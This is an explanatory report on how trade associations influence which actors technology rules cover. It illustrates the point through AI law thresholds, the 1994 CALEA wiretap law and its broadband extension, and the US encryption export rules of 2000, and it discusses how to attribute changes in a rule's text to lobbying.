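# How trade associations shape which actors an emerging technology rule covers

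## What decides who a rule covers, and what trade associations do about it

A rule's coverage is the set of people and organisations it binds. A covered entity is any person or organisation that meets the rule's definition of who must comply. Much of the argument over a technology law concerns coverage, such as whether a wiretapping law reaches internet services or only telephone companies, whether a drone rule reaches hobbyists, or whether an AI law reaches the company that builds a system or the employer that uses it. Trade associations, which are membership bodies that represent firms, professionals or hobbyists before lawmakers and regulators, regularly take part in these arguments, some to keep their members out of a rule and others to bring a competitor or supplier in.

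### Five places where a text sets its coverage

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates the questions of what a regulation regulates, whom, where, and from when. Drafters settle the "what" and the "whom" mainly through the definition of the technology, the definition of the regulated person, the list of exempted uses, any numerical thresholds, and the provisions on who may change these later.

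Changing a few words can change who a rule covers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state enacts one sentence: "No organisation may use software that scans people's faces without their written consent." Six organisations have a stake. A police force scans crowds for wanted suspects. A supermarket chain checks shoppers against a list of past shoplifters, and a corner shop with four staff does the same with a single camera. A bank compares people at its counters with photographs of known fraudsters. A museum counts its visitors and estimates their ages without identifying them. A software maker with thirty employees sells the program that the others run. The rule covers the first five because they use the software, but not the maker, which only sells it. Each edit below builds on the one before.

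| Place edited | The rule after the edit | Who moves |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the technology | No organisation may use software that *identifies people by their faces* without their written consent. | The museum drops out, because it identifies nobody. |
| Regulated person | No *company* may use *or sell* software that identifies people by their faces without their written consent. | The police force drops out. The software maker comes in. |
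| Exempted uses | The same, with *"except to prevent fraud"* at the end. | The bank drops out. |
| Threshold | No company *with 50 or more employees* may use or sell such software, with the same exception. | The corner shop drops out, and so does the software maker. |
| Who may change it | The same, plus: *"The attorney general may lower the number of employees by regulation."* | Nobody moves at once. The shop and the maker can come back in without a new vote. |

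The rule now covers only the supermarket chain, and the wording of the consent requirement has not changed. One edit brought the software maker under the rule and another took it back out, although its product may be running in a thousand shops.

Definitions of a technology can be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Schuett found that common definitions of AI are both. Many would cover a program that plays games. Those that define AI by success at achieving goals would miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failing makes the car more dangerous. Schuett proposes dropping the word "AI" from the scope clause and naming the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that cause the risk.

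Rules often define who they cover using two distinctions. The first is between public use of a technology, by government bodies, and private use, by companies or individuals. AI laws add a second, between the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on customers, workers or the public. Circular wording can blur the boundary even where nobody intended it. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which a "consumer report" must come from a "consumer reporting agency", and an agency is a body that assembles information in order to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used this circularity to argue that parts of the act do not apply to them.

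Exempting a use is one kind of carve-out, which is wording that removes a named group or use from a rule that would otherwise cover it. A 2026 Illinois bill on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship, already exempted some systems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, asked the committee to also exempt services marketed to developers or researchers, non-conversational features inside other software, systems confined to a narrow topic, and services sold to businesses for commercial use (CCIA, 2026).

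A threshold is a number, such as revenue or training cost, above which a rule applies. Some thresholds exempt small businesses, such as the one that frees US businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties in labour law. Others target large firms, as when the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, cites both examples and sorts possible AI thresholds by whether they measure the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's performance in tests, or its reach among users. It recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. It considers headcount a poor threshold for AI, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models as a small firm, while a headcount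 test would cover a huge manufacturer that was only trying AI out. A developer can estimate training cost before it starts training, but it learns how many users it has only after release, too late for any duty on how it trains. The working group also warned against letting firms decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, and pointed to an earlier AI policy of that kind in New York, which ended in "widespread null compliance".

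Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their day, and laws usually identify them by a compute threshold, meaning the number of calculations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers developers above 10^26, the same threshold that a US executive order used while it was in force from October 2023 to January 2025, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer calculations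 and stay below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends that legislators, if they use compute at all, use it as an easily applied first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look.

That drift is one reason the power to revise matters. The EU's regulator may consider signs other than compute, including test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can flag a risky model that falls below the compute threshold. Associations often want this power kept narrow. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposing a bill on automated decisions, sought preemption, which bars lower levels of government from making their own rules on a subject. The signatories also objected to state agencies "getting ahead of the Legislature and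 Governor". They asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, narrower definitions of the technology, and a focus on systems that fully replace human decisions. Together, the letter's requests and objections address four of the five places.

### Why firms act through associations

A trade association collects dues, has a board, and employs staff to argue for positions its members share. A firm that lobbies alone controls its own message and can ask for something that benefits nobody else. An association splits the cost of lobbying among its members and can present itself as speaking for an industry. It also makes it hard for customers who dislike a position to punish any one member for it.

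*The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying* (De Figueiredo and Tiller, 2000) sets out when it makes sense for a firm to lobby through a trade association and when to lobby alone. Associations work best when members share interests, because members will not pay to advance one another's goals. A firm has reason to lobby alone if making its case would reveal secrets, such as pricing plans, to competitors in the association. The same is true if it can win a special exemption for itself, even if the rest of the industry would like the same exemption. The paper examined contacts between telecoms companies and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in early 1998, which broadly fitted this account for large firms but not for small ones.

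An association's position gives more weight to some members' views than to others. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) found that many US associations give members formally equal votes but depend on a few large firms for money, and that large and politically active firms hold more than their share of board seats. Its opening case is the Financial Services Roundtable, which in December 2017 restricted membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven firms had to leave, including the insurer whose chief executive was due to chair the association. *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) similarly found that association spending rises when an industry's four largest firms become less profitable, but does not track the profits of the industry as a whole.

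Despite such rivalries, associations do reach agreement, and scope is often the easiest thing to agree on. A duty, such as an annual outside audit, costs each member a different amount, and a firm that already runs audits may welcome a requirement that burdens its competitors. An exemption for one member usually does not hurt the others, so an association can satisfy several members by combining their requests. Different industries can agree on scope for the same reason. In CCIA's *Memo of opposition* (2026), a coalition that spanned technology, health care, retail, cars, insurance, finance and the media opposed a New York health privacy bill because, it argued, the bill had "expanded far beyond its original" purpose. A hospital and a car dealer would struggle to write a common code for handling health data, but they could agree that the bill covered too much.

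Members' agreement breaks down when excluding one of them from a rule shifts the burden to another. Small firms favor a size threshold more than the large firms that would still be covered. Developers and deployers in the same association may each prefer that the duty fall on the other.

### The tools

A trade association's simplest tool is a letter to the committee that holds a bill. Many of these letters state a formal position. The most informative position is "oppose unless amended", in which the association offers to drop its opposition if the sponsor accepts changes it specifies. CCIA took that position on the Illinois companion bill and attached its own edits to the text. Such a letter is valuable evidence later because it shows what wording the association wanted and when.

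Trade associations make similar arguments in testimony at hearings. When Maryland considered a bill on AI developers and deployers, Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Maryland House Bill 1331* (2025) opposed it on behalf of car makers. Four days later, Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 1331 Developers and Deployers of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) opposed it on behalf of a group of technology companies.

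Model bills, which come earlier, are templates that a legislator can introduce with few changes. Whoever writes one chooses the definitions before any opponent has seen them. Companies, associations and campaign groups all use them. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 AI-related bills, sentence by sentence, with three templates, one reportedly developed by the human resources software company Workday and another by a civil rights group. They counted a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a template. This method can identify borrowed wording, but not who persuaded the legislator to borrow it.

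After a law passes, an agency often writes the detailed rules, and associations submit comments on the drafts. Some agencies also hold private meetings. The FCC requires parties to report these meetings, which creates a fuller record than most legislatures have and allowed de Figueiredo and Tiller to count 930 contacts over about two months.

A trade association that fails to narrow a coverage definition in committee can, as a last resort, challenge it in court. US courts may strike down a law whose terms are so vague that ordinary people must guess at its meaning.

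### Attribution

Attribution, meaning evidence that a change in a rule's text came from a particular group's request, is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose a shopkeepers' association had asked for the 50-employee threshold in the invented rule, and the threshold appeared a month later. The sponsor may have already planned it, since small-business exemptions are routine. A restaurant association and the governor's office may have asked for the same number. Or the request that led to the change may have been made in a phone call that nobody recorded.

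A California antitrust bill, AB 1776, shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying changed a bill, though the disputed provision concerned enforcement and not coverage. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a clause that let private parties sue, and lawmakers removed it in August 2026. CalChamber (2026) called the removal a "welcome surprise" because the bill's author had repeatedly refused to make it, so the chamber's lobbying may not have caused it, even though the amended text matched its position. The chamber may still have persuaded other legislators, who then pressed the author, but its account does not establish whether it did.

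Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains why such puzzles are common. A group that fails to get what it wants may still have prevented something worse. If a group shaped a proposal before publication, it looks inactive afterwards because it has no need to lobby. Participants' accounts are also unreliable, because associations may exaggerate their influence to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to deny being influenced. Dür compares three methods of measuring influence, which correspond roughly to three grades of evidence.

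The lowest grade is a match, where a dated document records the association's request for a change and the later text contains that change. Matches are easy to check and can pick up influence that worked entirely in private. But this method also counts changes that were coming anyway as the association's influence, and Dür expects it to overstate influence.

The middle grade is a credited change, one that is attributed to the request in an official record or by a participant. The attribution can appear in an agency's published explanation of its final rule or in a sponsor's statement in debate. Its weight depends on who makes it and what they stand to gain. An agency's statement that it accepted a particular comment is stronger evidence than an association's report of its successes to its dues-paying members.

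The highest grade, a tested attribution, applies when someone has examined the rival explanations, such as other groups with the same request, a veto threat, a cost estimate or a court ruling, and the association's request still accounts for the change. In the underlying method, which Dür calls process-tracing, the researcher follows the chain from what a group wanted, through its access to decision-makers and their response, to the final text. The method is slow, and tends to understate influence because private meetings leave gaps in the chain. A missing record therefore keeps a case in a lower grade, but it doesn't show that the association did nothing.

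## The 1994 wiretap access law: telephone carriers covered, information services exempt

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994, requires US telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. It gave police no new authority to wiretap. The final text covered far fewer companies than the first draft, but eleven years later a regulator extended the law to more companies without a new vote in Congress.

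### Why the FBI wanted the law

Since 1970, US law had required phone companies to help carry out court-ordered wiretaps, but no court had decided whether they must also design their equipment so that taps would work. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) explains that the question did not arise while police could reach a suspect's line with little help from a local monopoly. The break-up of the Bell telephone system, the growth of mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made tapping harder. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which police had met technical obstacles. The largest group, 54 cases, involved the limited capacity of mobile networks.

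The act requires a covered carrier to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen. The carrier must also supply the numbers dialled and received, deliver everything to a site the government chooses, and protect the privacy of other customers. It does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and holds the key. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for upgrades.

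### The definition, clause by clause

Coverage under the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) depends on the term "telecommunications carrier". The definition begins with anyone who transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire", meaning a business that offers its service to the public at large. The committee's examples included local and long-distance phone companies, satellite providers, and any cable operator or electric utility that sells telecommunications to the public.

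The definition then adds commercial mobile services, which brings in cellular companies.

The replacement clause lets the FCC treat a provider of switching or transmission as a carrier if it finds that the service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and that covering it is in the public interest. The committee described the test as whether the provider had replaced local telephone service for a substantial portion of the public within a state. Under that description, a new service would need many customers before the FCC could act. The enacted words could also fit a service that takes over part of what a telephone line does, however many people have switched.

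The definition leaves out companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services". These services store, process, retrieve or make available information over telecommunications, including electronic publishing and messaging. The committee named CompuServe, Prodigy, America Online and internet service providers as examples. The words "insofar as" mean that the exclusion applies to an activity, not a whole company. A phone company that also ran an email service would be a carrier for its calls but not for its email.

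Finally, the FCC may exempt any class of carrier by rule after consulting the Attorney General. The act sets no criteria for doing so.

A separate section limits the duty. It repeats the exemption for information services and adds two more, one for equipment and services that support private networks and one for facilities that only connect one carrier to another. The committee gave cash machine networks and stock exchange trading systems as examples of private networks, and noted that the bill did not cover private branch exchanges, the switchboards that businesses run for their own staff. Owners of exempt systems still have to cooperate with a wiretap order, but they need not design their systems to allow wiretaps.

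### How the list shrank

The FBI's draft bill of May 1992 covered far more actors than the 1994 law, including every provider of electronic communication services and every operator of a private branch exchange (FBI 1992). It exempted the federal government's own systems and let the Attorney General excuse classes of provider or individual companies. The FBI suggested that hospital telephone systems might qualify as one such class.

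A coalition of companies, trade associations and civil liberties groups attacked the draft that September. Senator Patrick Leahy (1992) placed its analysis in the Congressional Record in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*. The signatories included the United States Telephone Association (USTA), associations for mobile carriers and equipment makers, CCIA, the Software Publishers Association, the Electronic Mail Association and the American Civil Liberties Union. They argued that the draft covered "just about everyone", from online services to small businesses with their own phone switch, and they called the Attorney General's power to grant exemptions "vague and standardless". They noted that courts had authorised only 856 wiretaps in 1991, in a country with more than 138 million telephone lines. The coalition asked Congress to reject the bill and let industry and the FBI keep talking,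 and did not propose a narrower definition.

Congress did not pass the bill, and the next version was much narrower. The *Digital Telephony and Communications Privacy Improvement Act of 1994* (1994), a draft dated 9 February, applied only to common carriers, including mobile services, and their suppliers. Its definition no longer mentioned online services or office switchboards, so they were not covered.

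Leahy and Representative Don Edwards introduced their own bill in August. It still focused on carriers and expressly excluded information services and private networks. The coalition's members now disagreed. At a hearing two days later, USTA's president, Roy Neel, asked Congress to extend the bill to all telecommunications networks. His members feared losing customers to uncovered competitors, which would have lower costs and more secure networks. He also warned of "safe harbors for criminals". Jerry Berman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, defended the exclusions. This account comes from an EFF summary that David Farber (1994) circulated as *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing*.

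The United States Telephone Association (USTA) opposed broad coverage in 1992, when the draft covered almost every business that communicated electronically. Once the draft covered only USTA's members and a few others, the narrow scope became a competitive problem for those members. Congress kept the exclusions. The phone companies did better on cost, since the committee listed the four-year transition period and federal reimbursement among the provisions that responded to industry concerns.

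| Text | Who had to comply | Who was outside it | Who could change the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI draft, May 1992 | All electronic communication providers and private switchboard operators | The federal government | The Attorney General could exempt |
| Draft of February 1994 | Common carriers, including mobile services | Everyone else, by omission | Nobody |
| House committee and Senate texts, autumn 1994 | Common carriers, mobile services and any replacements the FCC added | Information services, private networks, links between carriers | The FCC could add |
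| Enacted law, October 1994 | The same | The same | The FCC could add or exempt |

The FCC's power to exempt classes of carrier was added last. It is absent from the text that the House committee reported on 4 October and from the U.S. Senate's *S. 2375* (1994), which the Senate passed on 7 October. The 1992 draft had given a similar power to the Attorney General. The committee's report was printed before the new clause was added, so it contains no explanation of the clause or of who proposed it.

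### Who can claim the exemption for online services

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) immediately claimed credit for the exemption. *Digital Telephony Act Passes!* (Townson, 1994) reprints a statement in which Berman declared, "We have carved cyberspace out of this legislation." By EFF's account, Leahy and Edwards concluded early in 1994 that some wiretap bill would pass that year, decided to write a narrow one, and asked EFF to help. EFF is not a trade association, but it coordinated a coalition of more than 50 computer, communications and public interest organisations, and Berman testified for that coalition. Online and software companies therefore had a voice in the drafting through a body that could present their exemption as a privacy measure.

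The official record fits this account. The House committee discussed the bill's narrow scope under privacy, not in its list of concessions to industry. It wrote that covering every provider "was not practical" and that no law enforcement need justified it. Edwards also asked EFF to forward internet users a memo reminding them that the bill did not cover the internet, and EFF (1994) published it. None of this confirms how much of the wording EFF supplied.

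EFF also took credit for more than the drafts support. It contrasted the final bill's limit to common carriers with the FBI's earlier bills, but the February draft already had that limit. EFF's role is clearer in the express exclusion of online services, which the February draft lacked. Other opponents may explain the earlier narrowing to common carriers. A memo described by EPIC, a privacy organisation, shows that the General Services Administration, the federal government's largest buyer of telecommunications equipment, strongly opposed the 1992 plan. The exclusion of information services is best graded as a credited change, because EFF described its own part and the sponsors' public statements are consistent with that account, but nobody has ruled out the other explanations.

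Not all civil liberties groups accepted the bargain. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had signed the 1992 analysis, was still urging opposition in September 1994 with a list of "One Hundred Reasons" that the online newsletter Cu Digest (1994) carried.

### How broadband came under the law

At the August 1994 hearing, FBI director Louis Freeh acknowledged that the exemption might leave some areas open to criminals. He expected Congress to return to the subject if necessary. Berman replied that online traffic travelled over the lines of covered carriers, so police could tap it there. The House committee gave a similar reason for leaving the internet out.

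That argument suited dial-up access, in which customers reached the internet through an ordinary telephone call. Cable broadband customers could get online without using a telephone company's switch, the tapping point that Berman and the committee had relied on. This removed much of the reason for the exemption, though its wording had not changed.

The FCC's 1999 definition of a carrier included cable operators and utilities that sold telecommunications to the public, but not internet service providers, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. In March 2004 a group of law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to reconsider whether to cover internet providers. The replacement clause already let the FCC add companies without going through Congress.

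In August 2005 the FCC ruled that two kinds of service could count as replacements for services the act already covered: broadband access from companies that owned their own lines, which had replaced dial-up access, and internet telephony that connected to the public telephone network, which had replaced ordinary calls. The ruling did not cover calling services that did not connect to the telephone network or internet providers that did not run their own lines.

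The FCC's decision to cover internet providers looks like a reversal, because the committee had used an internet provider as an example of an excluded business. The words "insofar as" allowed the FCC to treat a company as an information service when it stored a customer's email and as a carrier when it moved the customer's data. The committee's report had called for a narrow reading of the act's requirements, but the statute itself gave the FCC the power to extend coverage.

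The newly covered companies got worse terms than the telephone companies had. In May 2006 the FCC confirmed a deadline of 14 May 2007, required carriers to pay for compliance on equipment installed after 1 January 1995, and refused to create a national surcharge to recover the cost. The following month, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the extension to broadband and internet telephony.

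The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, led the challenge in that court. Many of its members owned the cables linking their dormitories and offices, so a rule for broadband providers with their own lines might have covered them. After the challenge failed, universities relied on the private-network exemption, arguing that a campus network serves students and staff, not the public.

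That argument has support in the 1994 record. The committee treated bank networks as private even when they used services from telephone carriers. But it wrote that a carrier that gives a customer access to a publicly switched network must comply. On that reasoning, the company that sells a university its internet connection is covered, while the campus network is not. A university that runs its own link to the outside has a weaker case for exemption.

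Congress had written this exemption twelve years earlier, with banks as the main example, so the council did not win it, but the council did show its members' interest in keeping it. The exemption lasted better than the one for online services. A network is private because of whom it serves, and faster equipment does not change that. Whether an internet connection was an information service or a replacement for the telephone depended on how people got online, and the act had left that judgment to the FCC.

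### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes over CALEA have been about what carriers must do rather than who counts as a carrier. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted section 105, which covers the security of wiretapping equipment, as requiring carriers to protect their networks more generally. It was responding to Salt Typhoon, a China-backed hacking campaign that officials believe affected at least 600 organisations, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules* (2025).

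The commission reversed itself by two votes to one on 20 November 2025. In the new order, the FCC (2025) called the January ruling unlawful because it had stretched a provision about lawful wiretaps. USTelecom, the successor to USTA, welcomed the reversal in its *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), together with the mobile industry's CTIA and the cable industry's NCTA. The statement shows that the three associations supported the outcome, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

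Neither decision added or removed a class of carrier. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* still has its 1994 wording, including the replacement clause that the FCC used in 2005.

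## Encryption export rules: private buyers freed, government buyers held back

CALEA helped police tap a line, but a tap reveals little if the message is encrypted, meaning scrambled so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law limited the encryption that US companies could sell abroad, though never what Americans could use at home. During the 1990s, whether a company needed an export licence came to depend mainly on who the buyer was. By January 2000, US companies could sell almost any encryption product to almost any private buyer, but they still needed a licence to sell specialised products to foreign governments. Companies therefore had a reason to dispute which buyers counted as governments.

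### Why encryption needed a licence

After the Second World War almost all cryptography was military, and the State Department regulated its export as a munition. Exporters needed approval for each sale and had to name the final customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains why this system worked badly for commercial software. Approval could take weeks or months, and software makers that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customers were. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

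The government wanted to protect its ability to intercept foreign communications and, increasingly, to help police read the messages of criminals and terrorists. Export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay to build two versions of each product.

Officials at first sorted products by strength, measured by key length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. A 1992 deal between a leading software maker and the government gave products with keys of up to 40 bits a quick route to approval. By January 1997 a 40-bit key could be broken in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Strength also didn't distinguish civilian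 products from military ones, because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is good enough to protect a top-secret message.

### Relief for one sector at a time

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years. In a key recovery system, a third party holds a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority.

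Banks got relief early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The State Department had already let some 56-bit products go to financial institutions and to foreign subsidiaries of US companies. In May 1997 the Commerce Department agreed to approve products of any key length that were designed specifically for financial transactions. For two years it would also approve strong general-purpose products for transactions between banks, if their makers agreed to develop a version with key recovery. CCIA complained that this condition undermined the security the products were supposed to provide.

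In 1998 the administration extended the favourable treatment to insurers, health and medical organisations and, with some limits, online merchants. It also let US companies send encryption of any strength to their own foreign subsidiaries for internal use, and dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. Because the sector exemptions depended on the customer, a US company could sell a strong product to a foreign insurer and still need a licence to sell the same product to an airline.

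### The rule of January 2000

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would stop using key length as the main test. The Commerce Department's export office published the new rule on 14 January 2000, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). It gave exporters two main permissions, neither of which applied to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria:

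- After a review by the Bureau, a company could export any encryption product, of any key length, to individuals, companies and other non-government buyers.
- If the Bureau classified a product as "retail", the company could export it to any buyer, including a foreign government.

To count as retail, a product had to be sold through independent shops, designed specifically for individual consumers, or sold in large volume by mail order, telephone or internet. It also had to have encryption that users could not easily change and that nobody had customised for a particular customer, need no substantial support to install or use, and not be network infrastructure such as a high-end router. Help-desk calls did not count as substantial support, but a service contract did. The Bureau also treated a product as retail if it worked like one it had already classified that way, or if it was restricted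 by design to securing financial communications.

The rules defined a "government end-user" as a foreign central, regional or local department or agency, or another body performing governmental functions. The term included government research institutions, international governmental organisations, and government corporations that made or distributed military goods. It excluded utilities, telephone companies, internet providers, banks, transport services, broadcasters, schools, civilian health services, shops, and manufacturers that did not make or distribute military goods. State ownership alone did not make a buyer a government end-user, so a state-owned bank counted as a private buyer.

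Two hypothetical products show how the definitions worked together. One is a boxed program, sold in computer shops, that encrypts a user's files. The other is a private network system that a US company adapts to each customer's specifications and maintains under a service contract.

| Product | Sale to a foreign bank | Sale to a foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed consumer program | Allowed after review | Allowed once the Bureau classifies the program as retail |
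| Custom network system | Allowed after review | Licence required |

The boxed program meets the retail test, so the ministry can buy it. The network system fails the test because its maker customises the encryption and provides substantial support. The bank can still buy it, even if the state owns the bank. The seller could begin supplying the bank if the Bureau had not responded within 30 days of a complete request, but this did not apply to sales to governments.

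The ministry might still have been able to get a licence. The Bureau said it might look favourably on civil uses such as pensions, tax collection and communication with citizens, but its examples did not include a foreign ministry's diplomatic messages. The ministry could not avoid the licence requirement by hiring an internet provider, because the provider needed a licence to use a non-retail product for a service specific to a government. A company offering non-retail software for download had to block government internet addresses and have each buyer confirm that the software was not for a government end-user.

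### From the first draft to the final text

The Commerce Department circulated its first draft, dated 19 November 1999, to several companies before publishing the rule. A second draft followed on 17 December. Most of the changes to the buyer and product definitions came between these two drafts.

| Provision | 19 November 1999 | 17 December 1999 | 14 January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | Sold in independent shops, or designed for consumers and sold directly by the manufacturer | Also large-volume sales by mail, telephone or internet, and products equivalent to retail ones | Same |
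| Government buyers | Included "quasi-government agencies and State enterprises", but not banks, utilities or most manufacturers | Dropped that phrase, excluded internet providers and shops by name, and added international organisations | Same |
| Telecoms and internet providers | Providers with any state ownership needed a licence to use non-retail products, except for four listed purposes | Ownership no longer mattered, but government-specific services and bulk encryption of network backbones needed a licence | Only government-specific services needed a licence |
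| Publicly available source code | Free of review if no proprietary commercial agreement or restriction applied | Free of review even if users had to pay a royalty, with notice to the Bureau | Same |

The change for telecoms providers mattered most to companies selling network equipment. Under the first draft, a telephone company in which the state held even a small stake faced restrictions that a private competitor did not. The final rule based restrictions on the service provided instead of on ownership. The Bureau also dropped the licence requirement for backbone encryption, but it began requiring exporters to report sales of network infrastructure to these providers by the time of export, while other reports were due only twice a year.

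The source code change helped programmers who published their work. *Encryption Technology* reports that an earlier draft had no provision for open source code, but the draft that the Commerce Department (1999) circulated in November already contained a narrower one.

### Who asked for the changes

Americans for Computer Privacy was the main industry coalition. More than 100 companies and organisations formed this single-issue group in March 1998 to oppose export controls and mandatory key recovery. Its members included trade associations such as the Business Software Alliance and CCIA, an original member, along with firms such as Microsoft and America Online and groups from outside the industry such as the National Rifle Association.

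It had welcomed the September announcement, but its executive director, Ed Gillespie, called the November draft "a complex morass of regulations". *Critics attack encryption proposal* (Rodger, 1999) reported more specific complaints. Critics said nobody knew which network software counted as retail, since shops now sold even difficult products. They also asked whether the Italian car maker Fiat, less than 10 percent state-owned, would count as a government. Industry representatives who had met Commerce officials said nobody knew what a "low-end" server was. William Reinsch, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, replied that the draft was unfinished and that his department wanted to fix it.

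The December draft addressed two of these complaints by widening the retail category and removing the reference to state enterprises that had made Fiat's position uncertain. Under the new wording, a company that only made cars was not a government end-user, no matter how large the state's stake. The complaint about "low-end" servers got no answer, and the final rule used the term for both routers and servers without defining it.

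The Bureau of Export Administration's introduction to its *Revised Draft of the BXA's Proposed Encryption Regulations* (2000) described the new text as reflecting comments on the first draft, and listed substantial changes to the sections on source code, retail products, reporting, and the definition of governments. In the November draft, the Bureau had already asked for information about source code and internet providers, so it might have rewritten those sections anyway. It had not named the definitions of "retail" and "government" among the areas where it most wanted information, so the changes to them are better evidence that the comments had an effect.

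This change was credited to the commenters as a group. Gillespie's published criticism concerned the draft's complexity and proposed no wording. In March 1999, CCIA (1999) had supported relief for both generally available and custom-designed products, but the final rule granted relief for custom-designed products only when the buyer was private. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* (2000) lists the Information Technology Association of America and Americans for Computer Privacy among 19 commenters. Those comments responded to the January rule, so they cannot explain changes made in December.

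Others had access to the officials writing the rule. PECSENC (1999), the encryption subcommittee of a council that advises the president on exports, sent recommendations to the Bureau in July 1999. Its chairman ran the security company Cylink. Sun Microsystems negotiated with the White House through one of its own executives. Dick Armey, the House majority leader, wrote to the attorney general on 6 December with concerns about the draft, according to an EFF archive. Comments were due the same day. Any of these people could have asked for the same edits.

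### Why the administration moved at all

The decision to free private buyers came in September, before either draft, and several pressures had been building by then.

Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the 1999 version of the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act with 204 co-sponsors, and the number later reached 258, a majority of the House. The bill would have let companies export a wide range of encryption products without a licence after a single 15-day technical review. For strong custom products, it mainly distinguished military from non-military uses, so a civilian ministry might have been able to buy one without the licence that the January rule still required.

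Despite the bill's support in the House, five committees reported five different versions, and those from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would have allowed strict export controls. Diffie and Landau write that supporters also lacked the votes to override the veto that President Clinton had promised. They argue that the administration gave way in September to avoid the loss of control that a new law would bring. CCIA (2000) said that the bill had "provided the impetus" for the new policy. CCIA had campaigned for the bill and had an interest in its reputation, but it credited Congress rather than its own work on the drafts. Zoe Lofgren, one of the bill's main sponsors, told Schwartz (2000), in *U.S. Eases Encryption Export Rules*, that the regulations had achieved so much of the bill's purpose that pressing ahead with it would be a mistake. Congress took no further action. If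 associations influenced the September decision, they probably did so mainly by building support for this bill.

The companies' best argument was foreign competition. A George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A 1998 Economic Strategy Institute report estimated that existing policy would cost the US economy $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002, though the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was. CCIA's president, Ed Black, testified in May 1999 that skilled people would leave for foreign rivals. Officials answered that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised.

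In 1998, Network Associates showed how easily a company could get around the controls. Its email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, was too strong to export, so Network Associates arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version from a book containing the program's specifications. Network Associates could export the book legally, and it gave the Swiss programmers no technical help.

Court challenges put pressure on a different part of the rules, the limits on publishing source code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code online, argued that the licensing system restricted free speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion on 30 September and agreed to rehear the case. Two other challengers, Philip Karn and Peter Junger, had lost in lower courts by then, although Junger won an appeal in April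 2000. These cases may help explain why the new rule let programmers post public code after notifying the Bureau, but not why it let a foreign bank buy a custom network system.

The coming presidential election may have affected the timing. Vice President Al Gore was running, and Diffie and Landau note that the old policy was unpopular in Silicon Valley, whose support his campaign wanted. They add that the military was trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not export.

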